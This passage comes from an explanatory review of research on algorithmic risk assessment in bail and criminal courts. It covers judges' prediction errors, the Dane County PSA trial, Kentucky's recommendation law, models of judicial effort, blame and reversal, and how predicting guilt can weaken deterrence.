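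The judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges detained extra people at every level of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous defendants. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and detaining low-risk people accused of something serious. The judges had never seen this algorithm, so the study shows what it might achieve by replacing them, which may be quite different from what it would achieve by advising them.

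A judge who seems to predict badly may care about something else, such as a defendant's children. Rambachan (2024) therefore reanalyzed the same data using weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he still found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every case to the judges. Whether the algorithm should decide every case depended on how one values the different outcomes.

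Rambachan's 20% is compatible with the 90% from the mid-Atlantic city. The 20% is a minimum and includes only judges whose errors can be detected even under weak assumptions about their aims, whereas the 90% includes every judge with a worse misconduct rate than the algorithm. The data also come from different cities.

### How far court records predict judges' decisions

In New York, a model that Kleinberg's team trained to imitate judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did. This makes sense if judges have reasonable habits but apply them inconsistently.

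*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The 21 magistrates who heard them released 17.5% of defendants on a personal bond, without requiring cash bail. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for a short series of yes-or-no questions, about facts such as age and earlier warrants, that would reproduce the magistrate's decisions. For 17 of the 21, they found a series that matched at least 85% of the decisions.

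That figure overstates the models' accuracy, because the researchers first removed about 18% of the cases as "unexplainable", meaning that none of the good models for the magistrate concerned got them right. With those cases included, the best model's accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99%, depending on the magistrate.

Private information should show up in the removed cases. The researchers read the files of 100 of them and could explain every one. Some contained form errors, such as ticks in two mutually exclusive boxes. In others, the magistrate knew about charges in another county, or about details of the incident that the database doesn't record. For example, two men faced the same class of family assault charge, but the magistrate released only one of them on a personal bond because the other's attack was much more severe. So private information changes some decisions in Harris County,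 but probably in fewer than a fifth of cases. Manchanda and colleagues did not examine whether the defendants reoffended, so their study can't show whether private information improved those decisions.

In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The magistrates may simply have different thresholds for release, but a defendant's result still depended heavily on which magistrate heard the case, and that is not information about the defendant.

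### The Dane County trial

None of these studies shows what would have happened if the same judge had decided without a score. Researchers need an experiment to find that out. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues showed a judge the PSA in a random half of cases, according to whether the case number was odd or even. The trial had only one judge, as Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the final results may differ.

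A computer calculated the PSA for every case, so the researchers know its recommendation even when the judge didn't see it. The table is based on counts from Imai and colleagues (2024).

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
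| Signature bond (signed promise), then a new offence | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 52.4% | 53.1% |

The judge agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases without seeing it, so high agreement doesn't mean that a judge is following a tool. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by less than six percentage points. Her overall use of cash bail stayed almost unchanged, because moving towards the PSA led her to impose cash bail on some people she would otherwise have released and to release others she would otherwise have required to pay it.

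Imai and colleagues count two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then offends, and imposing cash bail on someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. Because of the selective labels problem, the total number of errors of the second kind can't be measured, but the experiment can measure how much it changes when the judge sees the PSA. Because the cases were divided at random, about the same share of people in each half would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge correctly gives signature bonds to 0.7 percentage points more people when she sees the PSA, she must be imposing needless cash bail on 0.7 points fewer.

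In these counts, the two kinds of error together fell by just under two points when the judge saw the PSA. Chance could easily produce a drop of that size, and Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA did not significantly improve her decisions. They also found no significant effect on either kind of error alone, or for men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants separately.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the trial reasonably large and conclude that such tools are far from transforming criminal justice. The trial does make a large benefit unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a small one, because the margin of error on these counts is about seven points either way. Agreement rose by about six decisions in every hundred. If the PSA changed only those decisions, its effect would have been hard to distinguish from chance even if every change had been correct.

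The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the court had simply followed the PSA. They could only calculate a range, because nobody knows how people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Even so, the PSA alone would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. It would also have made more errors in total for non-white defendants, though the total for all defendants is less certain. The judge alone does clearly better only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offence. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better, and the PSA did not do clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

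Llama 3, an open-weight language model, also made harsher decisions than the judge when the researchers gave it the PSA's inputs. This is weak evidence about newer models, or about a model with access to the whole case file.

### Why the two bail studies differ

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm, while the Dane County judge seems to have done better than hers. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers made the comparison. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release exactly as many people as each judge did, so only the choice of people mattered. Imai and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations unchanged, and these called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%. A rule that imposes so much more cash bail will impose more of it needlessly, even if it ranks defendants well. If Dane County had set its grid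 to recommend cash bail only for the riskiest quarter, the PSA might have matched or beaten the judge, so the trial is better evidence about the county's grid than about the scores behind it.

The judges also had different information. In Dane County, the judge could read a police officer's account of the arrest and hear from the defence lawyer. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the sheet before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, usually with no prosecutor present, so they had less chance to learn anything that would justify overriding the score. The Dane County data also cover only one judge, who may be able to beat an algorithm even if only a tenth of judges can.

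The lack of improvement in Dane County fits the mid-Atlantic findings well. A score can't help much if it rarely changes the judge's mind, or if she keeps overriding it in the wrong cases. Imai and colleagues looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it didn't, and found no sign that seeing the PSA helped the judge choose which recommendations to reject. They also calculated that it would be best to show her the PSA only when both numerical scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on, but this would have reduced errors by only about one point.

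### How an experiment can change the judge's response

Imai and colleagues assume that seeing the PSA in one case doesn't affect how the judge decides the next. Raji and Liu doubt this. People like to be consistent, so a judge who gets a score in only half her cases may decide to ignore it in all of them. She might also learn how the scores work and apply the same reasoning when she doesn't have one. Either way, decisions in the two halves of the experiment would differ less than decisions in a court that always uses the tool and a court that never does.

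In one of Raji and Liu's models, the chance that a judge follows the tool when she disagrees with it is *b* + *a* × (the share of her cases with a score). If *b* is 10% and *a* is 40%, she follows it in 30% of disagreements during a trial that shows her half the scores, but would do so in 50% if the court adopted the tool for every case. If the share of cases in which the tool recommends cash bail is 10 points higher than the share in which she would impose it, the trial would show a three-point increase in cash bail instead of the five-point increase that full adoption would cause.

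The bias can also go the other way. If a judge tires of warnings and stops responding after too many high-risk scores, a trial that shows her only half of them will make the tool look more influential than it would be in daily use. Raji and Liu suggest assigning the tool by judge instead of by case, but that would require many judges, and the Dane County trial had only one.

Imai and colleagues tested whether one case affected the next and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffled the order of the cases, which keeps the share of cases with a score at one half. The test therefore can't detect an effect of that share. Raji and Liu rely on models and simulations, which show that the trial could have mismeasured the judge's response but don't establish that it did.

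Other research suggests that judges' responsiveness to recommendations varies. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that in Kentucky, lenient recommendations made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases, a much stronger response than in Dane County. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct.

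### Laboratory studies of advice

Laboratory experiments let researchers control what people see. Typically, members of the public read a short description of a defendant, predict whether he will reoffend and earn more if they predict well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two experiments from 2019 in which some participants also saw an algorithm's prediction. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that seeing the prediction led people to change their answer in only 7% of cases. In Green and Chen's experiment, people who saw the prediction were more accurate than those who didn't, and they wrongly predicted reoffending less often for both Black and white defendants. But they were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone, and among high-risk defendants the advice affected predictions for Black and white defendants differently.

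These participants were not judges and had no responsibility for a real person's freedom. The descriptions they read usually contained only facts relevant to risk, without the distractions of a court file or a hearing, so they probably did better than they would have in court. But the descriptions typically gave them the same facts that the algorithm used, so they had no private information that could justify an override. The experiments therefore can't show whether a well-informed judge would improve on a score. They do suggest that people depart from a score even when they have no extra information, and that doing so makes them less accurate.

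## Judges who also want to save effort, avoid blame and avoid reversal

So far we have mostly assumed that the judge wants only to predict well, but she may have other aims. Cameron and Kornhauser (2023), in *What Do Judges Want?*, suggest that judges might care about the results and rules in their cases, their caseloads, or the effects of their rulings on society. They favour starting with a judge who wants the right result in each case, and show how to add the effort her work takes. The same method helps with risk scores, because each added aim changes the weight she gives a score in a different way.

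### Saving effort

A judge has to spend time to learn something the score leaves out. She might question the defence lawyer more closely or ask someone to phone the defendant's employer. This is worth doing only if the answer could change her decision and the improvement would justify the effort.

In the earlier invented example, 60% of the men who will be arrested again have recently lost a job, compared with 20% of the others. The judge thinks a needless detention is as bad as a missed offence, so she detains anyone whose risk is above 50%. If the score implies a 30% risk for each of 1,000 men and she doesn't ask about jobs, she releases them all and misses 300 offences. If she asks, she detains the 320 who lost a job, 140 of them needlessly, and misses 120 offences among the rest. That makes 260 mistakes, so asking prevents 40. The table shows the same calculation for other scores.

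| Risk implied by the score | Mistakes per 1,000 if she doesn't ask | Mistakes per 1,000 if she asks | Mistakes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 30% | 300 | 260 | 40 |
| 40% | 400 | 280 | 120 |
| 50% | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| 60% | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| 80% | 200 | 200 | 0 |

When the score implies a 10% risk, even a man who lost his job has a risk of only 25%, so she would release him anyway. When it implies 80%, a man who kept his job still has a risk of 67%, so she would detain him anyway. If she minds asking a tenth as much as she minds making a mistake, asking is worthwhile only when it prevents more than 100 mistakes per 1,000 cases. In the table, it does so only when the score implies 40% or 50%.

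Saving effort this way can make decisions worse overall, even if the score is accurate. Suppose the judge has no score and knows only that 40% of defendants reoffend. She asks about everyone's job and makes 280 mistakes per 1,000. The court then introduces a weak score that puts half the defendants at 30% and half at 50%, and she stops asking about the first half. If losing a job is equally informative in both halves, she now makes 300 mistakes per 1,000 in each. She has halved her work, but defendants and the public bear 20 more mistakes per 1,000. A stronger score that put half the defendants at 10% and half at 70% would cut mistakes to 200 per 1,000, even if she never asked about a job.

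The same thing can happen when a model predicts liability. In Hübert's *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (2019), the judge in a civil case chooses how hard to work, and her effort is the chance that she learns more about who should win. Leaving appeals aside, if she would otherwise rule for the defendant, her best level of effort is

value of a correct result × (chance that the plaintiff should win − chance that the new information is wrong) ÷ cost of effort.

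Suppose the value and the cost both equal 1, and new information is wrong 10% of the time. If the plaintiff has a 40% chance of being in the right, the judge's effort is 0.3. If a prediction lowers that chance to 15%, her effort drops to 0.05. Hübert's model doesn't include an algorithm, but a prediction would work like any other information the judge has before she starts.

Interviews suggest that judges use scores to save time. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of those assigned to pretrial hearings there. Hearings most often lasted about five minutes, and one judge received the reports only as each case began. Another said that scores helped most when he was in a hurry and had not read the file. A third found them most useful when they were very high or very low, as the table would lead us to expect. But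 a judge with five minutes per case may do little investigating even without a score.

### Avoiding blame

The selective labels problem also affects which mistakes judges are blamed for, because the public can see mistaken releases but not needless detentions. Judges in one of the courts Esthappan studied described a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making any decision that would put them in the next day's paper.

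Albright builds this difference into a model of bail. The judge chooses between harsh bail, which requires money, and lenient bail, which doesn't. Her only costs are to her reputation. She sets harsh bail when

chance of misconduct under lenient bail × cost to her of that visible mistake

is greater than

chance that harsh bail keeps him in jail × cost to her of his detention.

Suppose the man has a 30% chance of misconduct, and the judge loses 1 unit from a visible mistake and 0.4 units from keeping him in jail. Harsh bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, so her expected loss from jailing him is 0.20. This is less than her expected loss of 0.30 from a visible mistake, so she sets harsh bail.

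A recommendation to be lenient could change this decision in two ways. Under the first theory, the judge infers that the man is less risky than she thought. Under the second, she still thinks his risk is 30%, but a visible mistake would harm her less because she could point out that she followed the recommendation. If the harm to her falls from 1 to 0.6, the first product falls to 0.18 and she sets lenient bail.

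### The Kentucky test

To tell the two theories apart, a researcher needs a court that gave judges predictions first and added recommendations later. Kentucky did this in 2011. The state had used algorithms before trial since 1976, according to *Who decides?*, the Minneapolis Fed's plain-language account of Albright's research. The version in use from March 2011 gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, mostly for criminal history. A court officer described the case to the judge by phone and could tell her whether the defendant was low risk (0–5 points), moderate risk (6–13) or high risk (14–24), but she did not hear the number of points.

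From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the calculation of points unchanged. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". If recommendations matter only because they convey predictions, the law should have had no effect, since judges could already hear the risk level. If recommendations make a visible mistake less damaging to the judge, lenient bail should have become more common below 14 points but not above.

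Albright's data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions. She left out offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, since that could have changed which defendants came before judges. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of about half from the earlier 31%. The rise appeared at every risk score from 0 to 13.

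She then compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point cut-off, who should be similar. After the law, those just below got lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often. Some of this gap had causes other than the law, because judges heard these defendants described as "moderate" instead of "high" risk, and fewer of them had earlier felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, or about 40% of the 16% lenient-bail rate for defendants with 14 points.

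The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may therefore have been considering the prediction for the first time, which could account for part of the 6.2 points. To estimate how often judges had already used the risk level, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, who get the same recommendation. The gap in lenient bail between them was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which implies that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%. The March 2024 version of the paper gave 50% for these borderline cases, but the April 2025 version gives the lower range.

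Albright also examined people with 0 points who faced only misdemeanour charges. Judges can easily see that such people are low risk without a tool, but the share who received lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These results are hard to explain if recommendations only change judges' beliefs, but they are weaker evidence that judges were avoiding blame. The recommendation came from the legislature, so judges may have followed it because they thought they should, or because it saved them from giving a reason. Albright claims only that her results are consistent with a change in the consequences judges face for mistakes. Her data also cover less than three months before the law took effect. If lenient bail rose from 31% to about 46%, judges still required money from more than half of the people for whom the law recommended bail without money.

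Elections provide more direct evidence about how blame affects judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges were more willing to follow detention recommendations before an election, and that this difference disappeared shortly afterward. An algorithm's prediction is no more informative in the week before an election than in the week after, so the better explanation is that judges had more to lose before the vote.

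More lenient bail decisions do not necessarily reduce the number of people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, found that reforms based on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. This is compatible with Albright's findings if many of the people who no longer faced money bail would have paid it and been released anyway, or if judges later went back to setting bail as they had before.

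### Treating a recommendation as a reference point

Albright's judge suffers less from a mistake if she followed a recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) instead models a judge for whom going against a recommendation makes a mistake worse. She may fear an audit or a public outcry. She may also treat the recommended action as her reference point, and people tend to feel losses relative to a reference point more strongly than equal gains.

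Without a recommendation, the judge's threshold for detention is c/(1 + c), as before. Now let a mistake made against the recommendation cost her an extra Δ. If the sheet recommends detention, her threshold falls to

c/(1 + c + Δ).

If it recommends release, her threshold rises to

(c + Δ)/(1 + c + Δ).

In the next table, c and Δ both equal 1, and the risks are the judge's estimates after she has considered the recommendation and everything else.

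| Recommendation | Detains above | Man with a 40% risk | Man with a 56% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | release | detain |
| Detention | 33% | detain | detain |
| Release | 67% | release | release |

With either recommendation, the judge treats the two men alike, although she knows that one is riskier. Suppose the sheet recommends release for all 1,000 men with a 30% score. She could have kept her mistakes to 260 by using what she knows about their jobs, but with a threshold of 67% she releases everyone and makes 300. Because the recommendation is the same for all these men, it doesn't help her tell them apart, but it stops her from acting on what she has learned.

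McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger Δ never improves decisions in their model and can make them worse. In some settings, every way of giving recommendations is worse than giving none. The distortion is greatest in close cases, where either decision might be wrong. It disappears when the judge is certain which decision is right. For example, a judge who knows that immigration authorities will keep a man in jail can ignore a recommendation to detain him without worrying about Δ.

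One remedy is to make the more distorting recommendation less often. If judges are afraid to reject advice to detain, the algorithm should recommend release in some cases where its own prediction favors detention. Another remedy is to give no recommendation when the prediction is uncertain. Where judges see only a score, they may read a high number as advice to detain, so withholding scores in borderline cases could also help. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers did best when they always saw the prediction, but they did not have to fear public blame.

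McLaughlin and Spiess assume in their main model that, apart from Δ, the judge weighs mistakes as the public would. If fear of blame has already made her too cautious, a recommendation to release can correct this. Suppose a missed offence and a needless detention are equally bad for the public, but fear of bad press makes a missed offence feel twice as bad to her. She then detains defendants whose risk is above 33%, when the public would want a threshold of 50%. A recommendation to release that removes the extra fear brings her threshold back to 50%, while a recommendation to detain would lower it below 33%.

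### Avoiding reversal

A judge who fears reversal also has to consider how her decision will look to a higher court. That court can read the score and the written record, but it didn't see the hearing.

Suppose the score implies a 30% risk, and what the judge notices at the hearing raises her estimate to 56%. A reviewing court that sees only the 30% has a 40% chance of overturning detention and a 5% chance of overturning release. Detaining the man lowers her chance of being wrong from 56% to 44% but raises her chance of reversal from 5% to 40%. If she dislikes a reversal as much as a wrong decision, she releases him. To detain him, she would need an estimate above 67.5%, so her private information would need a likelihood ratio of about 4.8. Without the fear of reversal, a ratio of about 2.3 would be enough. The example ignores the chance that a reversal would correct a wrong decision or undo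 a right one. If she cared only about reversal, she would give her own impressions no weight and pick the ruling that best fits the record.

Fear of reversal matters more when a judge can't easily pass on what she knows. In Hübert's *Getting Their Way* (2019), the judge must put effort into discovering the facts and then into explaining them to the higher court. Explaining them is harder when she learned them by watching a witness than when she read them in documents. If she gives no explanation, the higher court may suspect that she learned nothing or is hiding something. If the court becomes too suspicious, she has little reason to investigate. Fear of reversal can therefore reduce how much private information she gathers as well as how much weight she gives it.

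*Appealing judgments* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2000) explains that American appeal courts defer broadly to a trial court's findings of fact but decide questions of law afresh. In its model of civil cases, the trial court and the appeal court try to estimate how a still higher court would interpret the law. The trial court has few resources for legal research and uses its best guess. The appeal court does its own research and also learns something from the loser's decision to pay for an appeal.

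This division gives a judge who fears reversal a way to use what she saw. If she finds as fact that the defendant lost his job last week and cites the evidence that convinced her, a higher court will probably accept the finding. A remark that he seemed unreliable is easier to challenge. She can expect no deference on how much weight the law allows her to give the score, because that is a legal question. In Wisconsin, where *Loomis* forbids treating a COMPAS score as decisive, a judge who openly relied on the score alone would risk reversal. She might still follow the score and cite other reasons, so fear of reversal could change her written explanation more than her decision.

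Early rulings on how courts may use scores could have a lasting influence. Daughety and Reinganum describe a related model in which appeal courts of equal rank rely increasingly on each other's decisions and less on their own research. The courts may settle on a wrong answer and keep it indefinitely, because they can reconsider only when someone brings a suitable case. Daughety and Reinganum also note that when a trial court relies on strong prior beliefs, people can have less incentive to take care.

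A judge's risk of reversal also depends on how well the loser can appeal. In *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, the judge favours neither side, but a loser with more resources is more likely to find her mistakes. If she minds a reversal more than she values a correct result, she leans towards the stronger party in close cases. In one of Hübert's illustrations, appeals are nearly twice as costly for the plaintiff as for the defendant, and a reversal matters six times as much to the judge as a correct result. She then rules for the plaintiff only if his chance of being in the right is above about 56%, instead of 50%. If the same reasoning applies at bail, judges would usually lean towards the prosecution.

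A judge who wants to avoid reversal may also work harder, because a better-informed ruling is less likely to be reversed on appeal. Hübert finds that appeals increase a judge's effort when she cares more about avoiding reversal than about reaching a correct result, as long as her investigations are reliable. If she cares less about avoiding reversal than about reaching a correct result, appeals reduce her effort, because she relies on the losing party to find her mistakes. Appeals could therefore either offset or add to the reduction in effort that comes from using a score.

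A judge's effort also depends on what happens after a reversal. In one of Cameron and Kornhauser's examples, the judge works to avoid procedural errors. If an error leaves the wrong result standing, her effort rises in proportion to how much she cares about the case. If she would instead hear the case again, she puts less than half as much work into each attempt.

### Selective use

A judge with several aims may rely on a score in one case and dismiss it in the next. Esthappan found this in all four courts studied, where judges questioned the scores' accuracy but still cited them when it helped. At the hearings Esthappan watched, mostly in one Midwestern court, judges commonly opened by saying that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When a score was inconvenient, they began with "despite" and gave their own view of the case.

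Some of these overrides may rest on useful private information. One judge rejected a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal record. Esthappan later saw the same judge interrupt a defence lawyer who was citing a low score, and detain the defendant because his gun had a high-capacity magazine, though the tool did not consider weapons at all. But several judges generally decided whether to trust a score by looking at the seriousness of the charge, a factor that New York's judges seemed to overweight.

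Esthappan concludes that judges use scores mainly to justify harsh decisions, since nobody punishes them for being stricter than a score suggests. But one judge in the interviews admitted citing the score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up, which is the kind of cover that Albright's second theory describes. Whether scores make such judges harsher or more lenient probably depends on how often the recommendations call for release.

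In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, but 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. Some judges may therefore follow advice they doubt, although a judge can also reach the recommended decision for her own reasons.

Interviews can't show how often any of this changes a decision. Judges may not know their own motives, and those who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. Esthappan did not measure the effect on release rates. The courts also differed, and judges were more sceptical where they hardly knew the officers who prepared the scores. Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which draws on interviews in Pennsylvania, reports that other judges resist the tools altogether. The American Constitution Society brief found that individual judges in Kentucky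 and Virginia varied enormously in how closely they followed recommendations.

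## Why deciding cases by predicted guilt can weaken deterrence

Unlike the aims discussed so far, which concern the case before the judge or the judge herself, deterrence concerns people who are still deciding whether to break the law. It matters most when a court decides whether someone committed an act, so the relevant prediction here is predicted guilt, not a risk score. Chen and Sigstad (2022), in *Machine Learning and Deterrence*, examine a court that has no judge and punishes people on predicted guilt alone. They don't expect courts to work like this, but leaving out the judge makes it easier to see how the prediction affects people's incentives.

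### The model

Each person in the model chooses whether to commit an offence, and people differ in how much they would gain from it. The court later receives data on the person's fixed characteristics and evidence of the act. The person can't know exactly what evidence will turn up, but they know how likely each finding is if they offend and if they comply. They offend if their gain would be greater than the incentive to comply.

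Only evidence of the act can give people a reason not to offend, because their fixed characteristics are the same whether they offend or not. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) makes a similar point about policing. If no crime occurs in an area, a camera there detects nothing and no officers come. A forecast based on past crime data still predicts crime there, so residents can't avoid the patrols by obeying the law.

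Chen and Sigstad assume ideal conditions for the machine. It estimates the probability of guilt perfectly from the data, as if it had learned from unlimited past cases in which the truth was known. Among offenders, how often each kind of evidence appears doesn't depend on a person's fixed characteristics, and the same is true among innocent people. They also assume that a tiny share of people offend whatever the punishment, since otherwise the machine might have no guilty people to learn from. If deterrence fails under these conditions, biased or missing data can't be the reason.

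### The rule that makes the fewest errors

The court follows a threshold rule, punishing everyone whose predicted guilt is above some probability k. Chen and Sigstad prove that no other kind of rule does better at avoiding errors. Suppose a court punishes 100 people who are each 60% likely to be guilty and acquits 100 who are each 80% likely to be guilty. It punishes 40 innocent people and acquits 80 guilty ones. If it punished the second group instead of the first, it would punish 20 innocent people and acquit 60 guilty ones, so both kinds of error would fall. The court can keep making such swaps until everyone it punishes has a higher predicted guilt than everyone it acquits, as under a threshold rule.

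Like the threshold for detention, k depends on how bad each error is. If punishing one innocent person is as bad as acquitting nine guilty ones, k is 0.9.

### The rule that deters best

In an invented example, the evidence against a person can take three forms.

| Finding | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Strength of evidence (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.5 | 0.005 | 100 |
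| Medium | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 |
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.955 | about 0.1 |

The weak finding actually points towards innocence, since it is almost ten times as common among innocent people.

Suppose the sentence is ten months. If the court punishes after a strong or medium finding, an offender has a 90% chance of punishment and an innocent person a 4.5% chance, so the incentive to comply is 8.55 months. If it punishes only after a strong finding, the incentive is 4.95 months. If it punishes after any finding, everyone gets ten months and the incentive is zero. For a fixed sentence, the court therefore deters most by punishing whenever s is above 1, that is, when the finding is more common among the guilty than among the innocent.

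Chen and Sigstad's ideal court also aims to punish as few innocent people as possible. It could create the same 8.55-month incentive by punishing only after a strong finding and raising the sentence to about 17.3 months. An innocent person's expected punishment would then fall from about two weeks to less than three days. Their best rule therefore reserves heavy punishment for strong evidence and allows punishment on weaker evidence only when the maximum sentence would not otherwise deter enough. The economist Gary Becker made a similar argument in 1968.

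Real offenders may not treat the two policies as equal. According to the Minnesota House Research Department's *Deterrence Theory in Criminal Justice Policy*, raising the chance that offenders are caught deters crime more effectively than increasing punishment. A 50% chance of 17 months might therefore deter less than a 90% chance of 10 months. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) finds that heavier punishment may not reduce offending at all when the evidence is mainly witness testimony that is hard to corroborate.

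Chen and Sigstad's best rule doesn't use the base rate, but it may set a lower cutoff for people who gain more from crime, because they need a stronger incentive. If fairness requires the court to ignore fixed characteristics, the best it can do is apply one cutoff for s and one sentence to everyone, again without using the base rate.

### Where predicted guilt goes wrong

A court that uses predicted guilt applies a different cutoff to each group. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a person is guilty are α/(1 − α) × s. His predicted guilt is above k when these odds are above k/(1 − k). Dividing both sides by α/(1 − α) shows that the court punishes him if

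s > [(1 − α)/α] · [k/(1 − k)].

When k is 0.9, the second factor is 9. The first factor depends on the base rate, which no single person controls. The table applies the cutoff to the three findings.

| Base rate (α) | Cutoff for s | Court punishes after | Chance of punishment if he offends | Chance if he complies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 171 | no finding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 81 | strong | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
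| 50% | 9 | strong or medium | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.855 |
| 99% | 0.09 | any finding | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At a base rate of 5%, even a strong finding raises predicted guilt only to 84%, so the court acquits everyone. This minimizes the weighted total of errors, in which a wrongful punishment counts nine times as much as a wrongful acquittal. Among 1,000 such people, the court would make a strong finding against 25 of the 50 who are guilty and about 5 of the 950 who are innocent. Punishing them all would prevent 25 wrongful acquittals but cause about 5 wrongful punishments, which count as much as about 45 wrongful acquittals. But because the court never punishes anyone in this group, its members have no legal reason to comply.

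When the base rate of guilt is 10%, a strong finding implies a 92% chance of guilt and a medium one only 53%, so the court punishes only after a strong finding, and an offender has an even chance of escaping punishment. When the base rate is 50%, a medium finding implies a 91% chance of guilt, so the court punishes after either. The gap between a guilty and an innocent person's chance of punishment is then 0.855, the largest these findings allow.

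At a base rate of 99%, a person with a weak finding is still 91% likely to be guilty, because almost everyone like him is. The court punishes the whole group, so a man who stays honest gets the same sentence as his neighbours. Whenever the base rate is above k, the cutoff for s is below 1, so the court will punish people on evidence that favours innocence. Chen and Sigstad point out that this can never be best for deterrence, because raising the cutoff above 1 would both improve incentives and reduce punishment.

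Minimizing errors conflicts with deterrence because the total number of errors depends on how many people are guilty and how many are innocent. If 50 people in 1,000 are guilty, acquitting all 50 adds only 50 errors. But a person deciding whether to offend cares only about his own chance of punishment if he offends and if he doesn't, regardless of how many others are guilty.

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) independently reaches much the same result. In its model, a court that wants only to minimize crime punishes whenever s is above 1, whichever group the person belongs to. The chance that a guilty person escapes punishment is then the same in every group, and so is the chance that an innocent person is punished. A court that instead applied one threshold of predicted guilt to everyone would be using information outside people's control, which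 distorts their incentives. The two rules coincide only if every group has the same crime rate.

### How more detailed data can make incentives worse

A model with more facts about people can divide them into groups whose base rates are further apart. Suppose 1,000 people have a base rate of 30%. If the model can't separate them, the court punishes after strong findings and everyone faces a gap of 0.495. Suppose the model then gets a new fixed characteristic that splits them into 500 people with a base rate of 2% and 500 with a base rate of 58%.

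| | Model can't tell them apart | Model separates the two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people acquitted | 150 | 39 |
| Innocent people punished | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Total cost of errors, counting a wrongful punishment as nine acquittals | 182 | 124 |
| Gap for the 2% half | 0.495 | 0 |
| Gap for the 58% half | 0.495 | 0.855 |

The new information reduces the harm from errors by about a third, so an audit of accuracy would show an improvement. But it also removes the legal incentive to comply for half of the people and strengthens it for the other half. Whether crime rises overall therefore depends on how many people in each half would change their behaviour.

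### When people respond and the model retrains

The analysis so far has held base rates fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) treats them as a result of the decision rule, since whether people comply depends on how well the rule separates those who comply from those who don't. Chen and Sigstad also let people respond and the machine learn from the new data.

Suppose everyone in a group would gain something from an offence. For 60% of them the gain is worth more than 4.95 months in jail, and for 5% it is worth more than 8.55 months. The sentence is again ten months, and the first model has learned a base rate of 30%. Each later model learns only from the latest round of behaviour.

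| Base rate the model has learned | Court punishes after | Incentive to comply | Share who then offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | strong | 4.95 months | 60% |
| 60% | strong or medium | 8.55 months | 5% |
| 5% | no finding | 0 | 100% |
| 100% | any finding | 0 | 100% |

Deterrence collapses in the third round because it succeeded in the second. Once few people offend, the model predicts that even a defendant facing strong evidence is probably innocent, and everyone learns that offending is safe. The next model then predicts that everyone is guilty, so obeying the law no longer protects anyone from conviction.

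A base rate of offending is an equilibrium if decisions based on it lead people to offend at that same rate. Everyone offending is always an equilibrium, but zero crime never is. If the model had learned that practically nobody offends, no evidence would be strong enough for punishment, and everyone would offend.

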